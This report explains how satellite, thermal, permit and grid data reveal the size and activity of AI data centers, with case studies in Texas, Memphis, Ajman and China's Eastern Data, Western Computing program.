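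Sharper pictures can sometimes show whether a building is running. Satellite cameras commonly record different colors a split second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites such traces on many cooling fans, along with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings were in operation. The Federation of American Scientists gives cars less weight because they indicate only that staff are probably there. It considers optical imagery better for tracking construction than activity. When satellite pictures don't show enough about activity, Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video or heat.

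### Where the estimates go wrong

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. In other cases, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these reference data after finding larger errors, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would otherwise be. A proper test would use sites that played no part in the adjustment.

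Larger errors are possible. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on operating settings that a picture can't show, such as fan speed. For Colossus 1 in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes the worst errors. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove far more heat for the space they occupy, and calculated 1.5 GW. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. At a site with fewer units, the same mistake could produce a believable number and go unnoticed.

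Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans that a satellite could see. Each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. This gap is considerable because Amazon owns the second-largest AI campus in the world, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power.

### Ajman: checking a builder's announcements

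Analysts can also use satellite pictures to check what a company says about its progress. The Federation of American Scientists tried this in the emirate of Ajman, where the Emirati company Khazna Data Centers is building what it called the region's first large data center designed for AI. Khazna announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters. The planned total of 100 MW is about the capacity of one building at Abilene.

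The study used eight free pictures taken between May 2024 and November 2025. The first was taken on May 3, 2024, more than five months before Khazna announced the project, and shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Anyone who saw it at the time would have known that something was being built there, but not what it was.

Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 picture from the day before supports this. Even at 10-meter resolution, it shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. A sharper picture from November 16 shows that the strip was the beginning of a road.

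The next announcement fits the pictures badly. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier, on April 3, shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part of the site. That picture doesn't completely rule out the claim, but later ones make it very unlikely. On May 28 and June 10, builders were still covering the dark base layer with what looks like concrete. On August 22, the metal frame was only nearing completion, and part of the eastern end was still open. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

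The schedule also slipped. In October 2024, Khazna planned to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025 and finished within 15 months. By April 2025, it had moved the first phase to December 2026. On November 13, 2025, work on the roof was well advanced, but the building was clearly not yet in service. Large data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to completion, so the original plan was unusually ambitious. The new date is 26 months after the announcement.

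None of this tests Khazna's figure of 100 MW, and the study makes no estimate of its own. It does suggest that photographing such a building before the roof goes on could reveal something about the inside. The layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argued that satellite pictures were of limited use for tracking the spread of AI compute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from pictures how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they use.

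According to the Federation's study, optical imagery can't show chips or anything else indoors, but it still gives independent evidence of construction and visible equipment, and allows broad estimates of capacity. The study's author had worked on the Epoch AI database, so the study shouldn't count as an outside endorsement of Epoch AI's method.

The evidence since 2024 favors the reply on power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 1 GW campus. Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips still apply. Abilene's chips are known from company statements, and the Omaha estimates show how much the computing capacity of similar buildings can differ.

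AI data centers are also hard to tell from other data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that over 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would turn up mostly buildings without AI chips. They think cooling might distinguish the AI sites, but that a government could hide the difference fairly easily. For international agreements, they would rather track the chips from the factory onward. Tracking would show how many chips there are, which pictures leave uncertain, but it requires access to the supply chain, whereas anyone can get satellite pictures of a building.

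### Permits, and why American sites are easier to read

Much of what analysts know about American campuses comes from paperwork. Builders need permits for air quality, water and construction, and local governments often post the documents online. Even a data center that runs entirely on grid power normally needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the generators and their capacity. Epoch AI uses that capacity to help estimate peak power, since operators often install enough backup for the whole site, though the largest AI data centers increasingly have less. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The application for the first two buildings at Abilene includes blueprints.

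Companies and utilities also publish information about their sites. Crusoe gave power and chip figures for Abilene in its 2024 impact report. In Memphis, the local utility released a satellite picture marking two substations for Colossus 1, with capacities of 8 and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation in a later picture, about the same size as the larger one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility has announced another 150 MW for the site, which supports this estimate.

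A permit is only evidence of a plan, which may change. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Wisconsin campus. A company may also exceed its permit, as the operator of Colossus 1 did with its turbines. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports, using data from a NASA satellite instrument, that nitrogen oxide emissions from the gas plant at Colossus 2 were far higher than its permit would suggest.

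American developers aren't always open about their plans either. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that there is no public list of planned data centers like the ones for power plants, and that developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

Analysts have much less of this material for China. The Federation of American Scientists names China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as countries with low transparency, where satellite pictures are especially useful. Pictures of Chinese sites are also somewhat harder to read. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, with only the cables visible. Substations in the UAE may also be indoors because of the heat.

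Cleared land, finished roofs and rows of cooling fans are as visible in China as in Texas. But at Abilene, analysts could compare the cooling estimate with five others, and they learned from company statements who owned the chips and who used them. At a Chinese site, the cooling estimate may be the only one available, and it could be off by a factor of two. Expansion is also harder to predict without permits, especially before builders have cleared the land.

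A Chinese analyst studying American campuses has a much easier task. The permits and earnings calls are public, Western companies sell high-resolution pictures, and Epoch AI publishes annotated ones for free. China could also use its own satellites. The Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite Technology sells pictures with a resolution finer than one meter from its Jilin-1 satellites, whose near-polar orbits take them over the United States. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists examines how often Chinese satellites photograph American data centers, or how sharp the pictures from China's military satellites are. These gaps hardly matter for locating the campuses, because the public sources are enough. They would matter more in a crisis if Western companies stopped selling new pictures, because China would then need its own satellites to see what had changed.

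## Heat and electricity as signs of activity: Colossus in Memphis and a bitcoin mine in Rockdale

A finished data hall with all its cooling units in place may still be idle, and an optical image often can't show whether it is running. Heat and electricity use are more direct evidence, because chips need power to run and the building has to get rid of the resulting heat. Environmental lawyers used heat to count running gas turbines in Memphis, and a satellite company used it to show which parts of a Texas bitcoin mine were active.

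### How much heat a site releases

A data center turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, because chips do no mechanical work and the signals leaving through the fiber carry almost no energy.

Take a data center with 300 MW of total facility power, about the size of Colossus 1, on 100,000 square meters of land, the size of the Ajman site. If it runs at 70% of capacity:

Heat per square meter = 300,000,000 W × 0.7 / 100,000 m² = 2,100 W/m²

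Midday summer sunlight delivers about 1,000 W/m², so the site releases roughly twice as much heat as it receives from the sun at that time. David Sailor, a researcher at Arizona State University, told Construction Dive that a good-sized data center releases 2,000 to 6,000 W/m², compared with about 100 W/m² for energy-intensive buildings in general.

The result depends heavily on the area. The Abilene campus has 1.2 GW of total facility power on 3.5 square kilometers, so at the same 70% it would release only about 240 W/m², or a quarter of midday sunlight. Much of a large campus is open ground, and the heat comes out at the cooling equipment.

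Satellites also detect only part of the heat, because thermal cameras record infrared radiation from surfaces, while most of a data center's heat leaves as warm air or water vapor. According to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), Sailor and two colleagues found that air-cooled units discharge air 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than the surroundings, in plumes that drift downwind. An overhead camera mostly detects the coils, fans and housings that this air warms rather than the air.

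### What thermal satellites can resolve

Free thermal images are too coarse to show individual pieces of equipment. NASA's MODIS instruments have pixels about 1 km wide, each covering ten times the area of the Ajman site. *HeatMat* (2026) reports that the American Landsat satellites record surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days. At that resolution, Ajman would fill about ten pixels. Users often receive Landsat's thermal data resampled to 30 meters per pixel, which adds no detail.

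The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026. The satellite has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so Ajman would fill about 8,000 pixels, and a large cooling fan would be between one and two pixels wide.

In coarse satellite pixels, new roofs and paving can be mistaken for heat from servers. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni et al., 2026) reported that the land surface around data centers warmed by 2°C on average after the centers began operating. The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellites were just measuring new roofs and paving, which on a sunny day can be more than 20°C warmer than grass. If such surfaces cover a tenth of a pixel and are 20°C warmer than the grass they replaced, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2°C even if every server is off.

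Masley also estimated the effect of waste heat. If all the heat from a 100 MW data center reached the ground within 1.6 km, it would add 12.5 W/m². Masley considers 2% to 5% a generous estimate of the share that does, which would warm the ground by 0.02 to 0.05°C. That makes waste heat a very unlikely cause of the 2°C rise. But Masley admits to having no good explanation for why the temperature jumped when the data centers opened and not during construction. Until someone explains that jump, a warm MODIS pixel is better evidence of a new building than of running chips.

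Coarse sensors can detect very large amounts of heat released into surface water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites a study that used free satellite data to track warm water from a 5,900 MW South Korean nuclear plant as far as 100 km from its outlet. Most large data centers release their heat into the air, where it can't be tracked this way.

HotSat-2 takes pictures by day and night in the mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Objects at several hundred degrees, such as the exhaust stack of a gas turbine, emit most strongly around these wavelengths and should stand out. Surfaces near air temperature emit most strongly around 10 micrometers. Other satellites measure sea temperature accurately by comparing two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to correct for water vapor in the air. HotSat-2 doesn't cover that range,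 so it can probably show that one cooling unit is warmer than the next more reliably than it can measure the temperature of either.

Weather, season and surface materials affect thermal pictures. Clouds block infrared radiation, and humid air absorbs some of it. On a sunny afternoon, the roof of an empty warehouse can be as warm as a running chiller, so night pictures are easier to interpret. In winter, cold outside air may do part of the cooling, so an operator can switch off some chillers while the chips stay just as busy. Bare metal emits little infrared radiation and reflects the cold sky, so it can look much cooler than it is.

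Evaporative cooling weakens the heat signal further. To remove 100 MW of heat by evaporation alone, cooling towers must evaporate about 40 liters of water every second. The vapor carries the heat away without making the towers much warmer than the air. On cold or humid days it condenses into a white plume, which can hide the fans from optical and thermal cameras but also shows that the tower is running. The Federation of American Scientists found both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1. The same amount of heat could therefore look quite different in two parts of the site.

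### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

On December 16, 2025, SatVu released a thermal picture of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, which it described as one of the largest data centers in the United States (SatVu, 2025). The mine's computers earn bitcoin by doing enormous numbers of simple calculations. SatVu didn't say when it took the picture, but its HotSat-2 satellite was not yet in orbit, so an earlier instrument must have taken it, possibly long before the release.

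SatVu says the heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant. This is plausible, because transformers warm up under load and a cold row of chillers next to a warm row is probably off. Comparing parts of one site in a single image also avoids some of the problems with weather and absolute temperature. But SatVu published no megawatt estimate or metered data to check the image against, and Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, attributed the findings entirely to the company. A dormant section may still be finished, because miners may switch machines off when electricity is expensive.

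In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors that it can often see a data center start up days or weeks before any announcement, and that its monitoring works regardless of weather. The weather claim can't be true under thick cloud. The start-up claim is reasonable for a clear night, but this one picture of a mine is little evidence for it. A proper test would compare dated pictures of many sites with their metered power. The Federation of American Scientists, which doesn't sell satellite pictures, is more cautious. It expects useful detail at 3.5 meters but leaves thermal imagery of data centers to future research.

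How often a satellite returns also matters, because each picture records only one moment. SatVu told Lagonsin's publication that a future constellation could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. That would help distinguish a section that was off for an hour from one that had never opened.

A large bitcoin mine and an AI data center can look alike in a thermal image. Both hold densely packed chips that may run day and night, and need substations and a lot of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated capacity of 10,275 MW, including sites of up to 500 MW. That total is about two-thirds of the IT power of all 99 AI sites in the Epoch AI database, so a search for heat would turn up many mines. Optical images may help tell them apart, since a mine has less need for rows of backup generators because an outage costs it only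 the income from the lost hours.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

The thermal pictures from Memphis showed how many of the gas turbines at Colossus 1 were running. Residents had noticed the turbines in the summer of 2024. According to a timeline in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the center asked the county health department for the turbines' permits that August, and the department found none. In January 2025, xAI (as SpaceXAI was then called) applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

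On April 9, 2025, the center released the aerial photographs of 35 turbines, taken on a flight with the nonprofit aviation group Southwings. Days later, Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 of them were running. An ordinary photograph could not show whether he was right, so the center and Southwings flew over again with a thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

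This is strong evidence against the mayor's figure. Turbine exhaust is far hotter than anything else on the site, so it was much easier to detect with the camera than warm chillers are from a satellite. It is weaker evidence of how much power the turbines supplied, because a turbine is also hot at low output and takes time to cool after it stops. In June, another group, Oil Field Witness, released video of exhaust plumes at the site, which suggests that turbines were still running two months later.

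The Southern Environmental Law Center was preparing a legal challenge and had an interest in a high count. But xAI defended the turbines as legal and didn't dispute their number. Its environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued in a webinar that the 35 turbines needed no permits because temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days, according to an article quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). A summary by the lawyer Walter Wright reports that the health department's director similarly said the department had no jurisdiction until the 364 days were over.

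The center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. On June 17, it gave formal notice that it intended to sue. xAI responded that it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously (Fortune, 2025). On July 2, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) confirms that none of the turbines had a permit before then. These records don't fit the Federation of American Scientists' account, which says xAI had already been offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024.

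The same dispute soon arose in Southaven, Mississippi, where the company was running turbines for Colossus 2. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the plant. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 turbines were running without permits. The company didn't respond to requests for comment, and Mississippi's regulator stood by its exemption for turbines on trailers.

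Floodlight also obtained public records showing that the company had used 18 of the plant's 27 turbines since at least November. That fits with the 15 running during the flight, since some turbines in regular use would be off at any given moment. Earthjustice put the capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 MW in a legal notice, or about 18 MW each. If the 15 running turbines had average capacity, they could supply at most about 275 MW.

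Heat from a power plant needs to be considered separately from heat at the data center. Gas turbines of this kind commonly turn only about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity and release the rest as heat, so they may release more heat than the data center they supply. Colossus 2's turbines are also in a different state from the data center.

All these pictures came from aircraft or drones. A government can't normally fly them over another country, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so it would have to rely on satellites. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, a turbine on a trailer would be only a few pixels long, although its hot exhaust might still stand out.

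### What optical pictures added at Colossus

In the Federation of American Scientists' study of Colossus 1, optical images were most useful for identifying the equipment. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks and square air inlets, which distinguish them from plainer backup generators. A thermal image may show only a hot spot, so an analyst also needs to know which machine is underneath.

The study counted 12 turbines at Colossus 1 in a satellite picture from October 19, 2025, and concluded that the company was keeping to its limit of 15. That was fair for Colossus 1, but the company had begun installing turbines in Southaven in August, so the count missed much of the company's generating capacity in the area.

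The same picture shows a full parking lot next to an open yard with what are probably storage containers. The study took the yard as a sign that construction or upgrades might be continuing at a site that had been running for a year. An analyst who stopped watching after the opening could miss later growth.

### Power lines, utilities and grid data

Substations and power lines show roughly how much electricity a site can draw. At Colossus 1, the utility reported in May 2025 that its new 150 MW substation was supplying 142 MW, so the substation's capacity was a good, though not exact, guide to the supply.

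Outsiders can learn of an expansion months in advance from a connection request, such as xAI's for more power at Colossus 1. A request is weaker evidence than a finished substation, because a company may change its plans or ask for more power than it ends up using.

A utility's own records would be much better evidence of activity. Most commercial buildings use far less electricity at night, while a data center's demand stays nearly constant. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a utility can see a steady load of 10 MW but can't tell from the load whether it comes from an AI data center. Bitcoin mines, metal smelters, chip factories and paper mills have steady loads too. Outsiders also need the utility's cooperation to see its records, and a rival government is unlikely to get it.

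Grid operators generally publish demand for whole regions, so one building is hard to pick out. A sudden disturbance can reveal more. In July 2024, about 1.5 GW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). Protective equipment disconnected many data centers at once because the voltage had changed too much. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports two such gigawatt-scale events in the same corridor. Anyone who saw the 2024 drop could infer that at least that much data center load had been running there, but not which data centers were involved or how much of the load was for AI.

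Grid data can be misleading when a site generates its own power. Colossus 2 would have looked idle in grid records while it was running without grid power. The turbines in Southaven and their emissions were better evidence of activity.

Even a complete account of a site's power supply doesn't show how much of that capacity the site is using. At the 60% to 80% of capacity that Epoch AI considers typical, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 would draw about 750 to 1,000 MW. A thermal image can't measure actual use precisely, because operators may run many fans slowly or a few at high speed, and all the cooling units can be warm while the chips are well below full load.

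### Power swings during training

Training may leave a more distinctive pattern in electricity use. Because the chips have to keep exchanging results, thousands of them raise and lower their power demand together. They may also pause together while the system saves a copy of the unfinished model. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), inference may involve smaller groups of synchronized servers and so cause smaller swings. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) reports that training swings in the largest facilities can reach hundreds of megawatts within milliseconds to seconds.

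Someone with a fast meter on a site's power line might therefore be able to tell training from inference. The pattern might also rule out a bitcoin mine, whose machines don't have to wait for one another. But researchers have often had to assume simple on-and-off patterns because they lacked real measurements. Steel mills also cause large, fast swings in power use, and an official at Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, has compared AI data centers to steel mills.

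Operators can also smooth the swings to reduce the risk of destabilizing the grid. One study found that a battery system could offset 40% to 60% of the swings, depending on the state of the grid. Thermal satellites can't detect even unsmoothed swings, because cooling equipment warms and cools too slowly to follow changes that last a second or less.

### Chips, owners and users

Heat and total power don't reveal the type of chip, so they leave the same uncertainty about computing capacity as the cooling estimates for Omaha. An operator could greatly increase a building's computing capacity by replacing its chips, without changing its heat or power use. Even if a meter showed that training was under way, it wouldn't show what kind of model the chips were training or for what purpose.

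Ownership and use are just as hard to see. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity at Colossus 2, the site didn't need different turbines or cooling units to serve the company. A foreign government tracking only the site's heat would have known that the chips were running, but not that a second AI developer was about to depend on them.

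## Eastern Data, Western Computing: China's program to move data centers inland

American companies tend to build data centers wherever they can get power soonest. Chinese companies need power just as much, but their government also steers them toward particular regions through a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算). The program aims to process data from the crowded eastern cities in inland regions that have more land, wind and sunshine. However, four of its ten official building areas are near the big eastern cities.

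### From local projects to a national program

Several inland data centers are older than the program. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, by sinocities, reports that China Telecom started work on one at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in 2011, and that the southwestern province of Guizhou began trying to attract the industry in 2013. Alibaba opened a large site near Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing, in 2016.

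The program's name first appeared in official planning in a March 2020 text from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). In May 2021, a government implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, named eight regions as national computing hubs. *China plans four more data center mega clusters* (Data Center Dynamics) dates the approval of the first four, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, to December 2021. The NDRC approved the other four in February 2022 and launched the full program on February 17. The government's website, gov.cn, ranked it with earlier national projects that carry water, gas and electricity across the country.

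In 2023, the government set up a National Data Administration to coordinate the work, and in July 2024 it tightened the rules on siting and energy. In April 2026, the Communist Party's Politburo made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics.

### Eight hubs and ten clusters

A hub is a region. A cluster is the smaller area inside it where the government wants companies to build their large data centers.

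| Hub | Clusters | Location | Capacity in 2024 (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Northwest of Beijing | 22.8 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Edge of Shanghai; Anhui province | No figure |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou, near the Pearl River Delta | 50.6 |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Two very large inland cities | 18 |
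| Guizhou | Gui'an | Southwestern interior | 55 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Northern interior | 50.6 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Northwestern interior | 50 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Northwestern interior | 31 |

One EFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second. The capacity figures come from Hanso and are too inconsistent to rank the hubs. Some cover a single cluster and others a whole province. They add up to 278 EFLOPS even without the Yangtze River Delta, while Hanso gives only 268 for the entire country in September 2024. The most likely explanation is that several local governments counted calculations on 16-bit numbers, which chips do faster than the 32-bit calculations counted in the national figure.

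Of the ten clusters, only Gui'an, Horinger, Qingyang and Zhongwei are both inland and far from the largest cities. Construction has also continued in the east outside the clusters. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) counts 36 data centers in Langfang, about an hour's drive from Beijing, whose users include Huawei and the retailer JD.com. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) found that the most advanced AI facilities were concentrated in the richest cities, while many western sites still did storage and general computing.

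The program has also spread beyond its original regions. Hanso describes affiliated projects in Xinjiang and Tibet, neither of which has a hub. Heilongjiang is now a pilot province for planning computing and electricity together, according to *推动算电协同布局深度融合* (常, 2026). The province is in the far northeast rather than the west, but it has plenty of wind and cold air.

### Which work goes where

The 2021 plan divides work by how much delay it can tolerate. The four hubs approved first are supposed to handle offline analysis, background processing and backup for the whole country. Data centers inside cities get the work that needs the fastest response, such as high-frequency trading and connected cars. The limit on one-way delay is 10 milliseconds for these city data centers and 20 milliseconds for the clusters. 央视新闻's *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (October 2026), a state television report, still used this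 division, with urgent jobs going to the east and those that can wait going to the west.

China Telecom had independently chosen much the same arrangement. Its cloud division, 天翼云 (2022), reported that it had decided in 2020 to put backup and offline analysis in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, and video and online shopping near the large population centers. The national plan therefore followed commercial practice at least in part.

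Delay matters less for AI than the plan implies. Light travels about 200 km through fiber in a millisecond, so a 20-millisecond limit allows up to 4,000 km of cable, or somewhat less because equipment adds delay. *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), from the state news site 中国网, reports that every province could reach all eight hubs within that limit by the end of 2025. A user in Shanghai would therefore hardly notice that a language model was running in Gansu. The 2021 plan lists AI inference among the jobs that need a fast response, probably because it was written with image recognition and factory control in mind.

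Training is even easier to move, and some of it has gone far inland. *算电协同（上）* (杨 and 张, 2026) reports that a company in Yiwu, a desert town in Xinjiang, provides 2 EFLOPS to the carmaker Changan in Chongqing for training self-driving models. The data travels about 2,000 km, and the results come back over the same network. Chongqing's plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2026), supports clusters of at least 10,000 chips in Xinjiang for the city's use. State television says Qingyang handles more than a quarter of the text that the country's independent large models process, but doesn't explain how the share was measured.

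### How the government steers construction

The government controls where data centers go most directly through permission to build. Under the July 2024 rules, gov.cn's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, new large data centers should go first to the ten clusters. They also set a target for the hub regions to receive at least 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. That target includes the three eastern hubs, so the government could meet it without sending most new capacity inland.

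Each new project also has to pass a review of its energy efficiency and renewable power plans. Officials have further leverage through energy quotas, which the 2021 plan promises to help projects obtain if they build inside the clusters. This help was valuable when Beijing held provinces to energy targets.

The efficiency limits favor cold regions. By the end of 2025, new large data centers had to reach a PUE of 1.25 or less, and those in the hubs 1.2 or less. Such limits are easier to meet in Inner Mongolia than in Guangdong. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has natural cooling for nearly ten months of the year. New hub data centers were also supposed to get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Operators can count purchased certificates toward renewable use, but some have their own supply.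 At Horinger, 360 MW of wind and solar power connected by a dedicated line covered 43% of one project's electricity needs, and its owner expected to reach 86% after an expansion in 2026.

Cheap electricity is probably the strongest attraction for companies. Xinhua puts the price of renewable power in Inner Mongolia at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. A data center that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each 0.1 yuan off the price saves about 88 million yuan ($13 million) a year. Tao reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered subsidies of up to 50% on electricity to large sites with Chinese chips. These subsidies seem to conflict with the July 2024 rules, which require local governments to end their discounts for energy-intensive industries but also include a promise of power for AI projects of national importance.

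Long-distance data connections can cancel the savings. According to Hanso, a private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can make up 75% of the cost of some computing jobs. Some routes are also indirect. For example, data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou before turning east. The price of the line may matter little to a company that trains a large model for weeks, but a small customer with a lot of data and a short job may pay less by staying in the east.

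The government has tried to fix this by building more links. The NDRC counted 145 trunk fiber lines around the hubs at the end of 2025. The July 2024 rules also encourage eastern and western governments to pair up and share the benefits, so that eastern cities have some reason to send their computing elsewhere.

### Investment and empty racks

In February 2022, officials expected the program to attract hundreds of billions of yuan a year, according to Caixin's *China Unveils Vast Plan to Build Regional Data Center Clusters* (2022). By June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan. The head of the National Data Administration put the total at over 200 billion yuan, including investment the program had prompted elsewhere. That total averages less than 90 billion yuan a year, which is below what officials had expected.

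Spending has evidently risen since then. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had committed at least 200 billion yuan in total to Inner Mongolia by the first half of 2026. Companies often announce the full value of a project before they build it, so such totals can exceed what has been spent. In 2024, sinocities added up announcements across the hubs and found that they came to almost 75% of a planned 400 billion yuan, but construction had not started on some of the projects.

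Filling the data centers has been harder than building them. China usually measures occupancy by the share of racks that contain equipment, and the government's target was 60%. In May 2025, an article from a Beijing telecommunications association, cited by Hanso, put the share at 34% to 41% in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Many western sites were storing data rather than processing it, and analysts joked about "Eastern Data, Western Storage". The association blamed the cost of data lines, incompatible software and local governments that had built data centers to get subsidies without knowing who would use them. Zhongwei now pays builders incentives only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

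These numbers don't show how busy the chips were, because installed servers may sit idle and a half-empty hall may have a few racks running at full load. The numbers are also out of date. AI use in China grew more than a thousandfold between early 2024 and March 2026, so much of the spare space may have filled up.

Under the July 2024 rules, a city whose data centers are less than half full after a year should not, in principle, plan new large ones. At 41% or less, Qingyang should have stopped planning them. But in July 2026, Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) described several data center buildings under construction there at once, with room for over 8,800 racks. Either Qingyang's occupancy had risen a good deal, or officials were not enforcing the rule strictly.

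Complaints about waste persist. The state newspaper article republished in *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (邵, 2026) listed scattered sites, poor coordination between regions and uncertainty about how much computing capacity the country has. A manager at the computer maker Sugon told Xinhua that shared scheduling had raised use across a network centered on Zhengzhou from under 50% to full capacity. Sugon sells such systems, so an independent figure would be more convincing.

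### The national computing network of 2026

The remedy in the 2026 plans is to treat computing more like electricity, so customers can buy it without caring where it comes from. In June, the NDRC described an "8+10+3" layout of the original eight hubs and ten clusters, plus three areas for coordinating computing with power supply. By then, a national platform for monitoring and scheduling was connected to about 70% of the country's AI compute. *算力互联互通行动计划*, an official plan for linking public computing resources, sets 2028 as the target date for basic nationwide connection.

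Such a platform could help the government find idle chips. It also gives officials a current picture of Chinese compute that foreign analysts lack.

Expected investment is much larger than in 2022. On July 31, the NDRC said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September, the industry ministry set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is about four and a half times the June 2026 figure. Neither the investment nor the target is limited to the inland hubs.

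A draft government plan would also spend about $295 billion over five years on a national data center network built with 80% Chinese technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubted that Chinese factories could make enough chips to meet the plan's 2028 target. If they can't, some of the new inland data centers may open with empty racks even though customers want the capacity.

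### Energy, growth or protection

Officials justify the program mostly by the need for energy, and the figures support them. Chinese data centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. On October 30, 2026, the National Energy Administration forecast that they would use 800 billion by 2030, or about 6%, as reported in 中国青年报's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026). The 2030 forecast equals an average load of about 91 GW. Western wind and solar farms have at times produced more power than the lines to the east could carry, and data centers beside them can use the excess.

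Economic growth is the other official reason. The 2022 announcement contrasted the less developed west with the east, and the NDRC presented the six networks in 2026 as a way to raise domestic demand. *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素* (董, 董 and 马, 2026) found that the program had increased regional growth, reduced imbalances between regions and lowered carbon intensity. But its company data end in 2023, less than two years after the launch, which is early to judge the effect of data centers that take a year or more to build and longer to fill.

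The official texts cover security at length, but in the narrower sense of protecting data. The 2021 plan calls for encryption, protection of personal information and better detection of data leaks. Neither that plan nor the July 2024 rules mentions air attack, missiles or keeping computing available in wartime. This omission isn't conclusive, as with the American companies, but local officials choose many of the sites, and someone would have to tell them if they were supposed to consider protection from attack.

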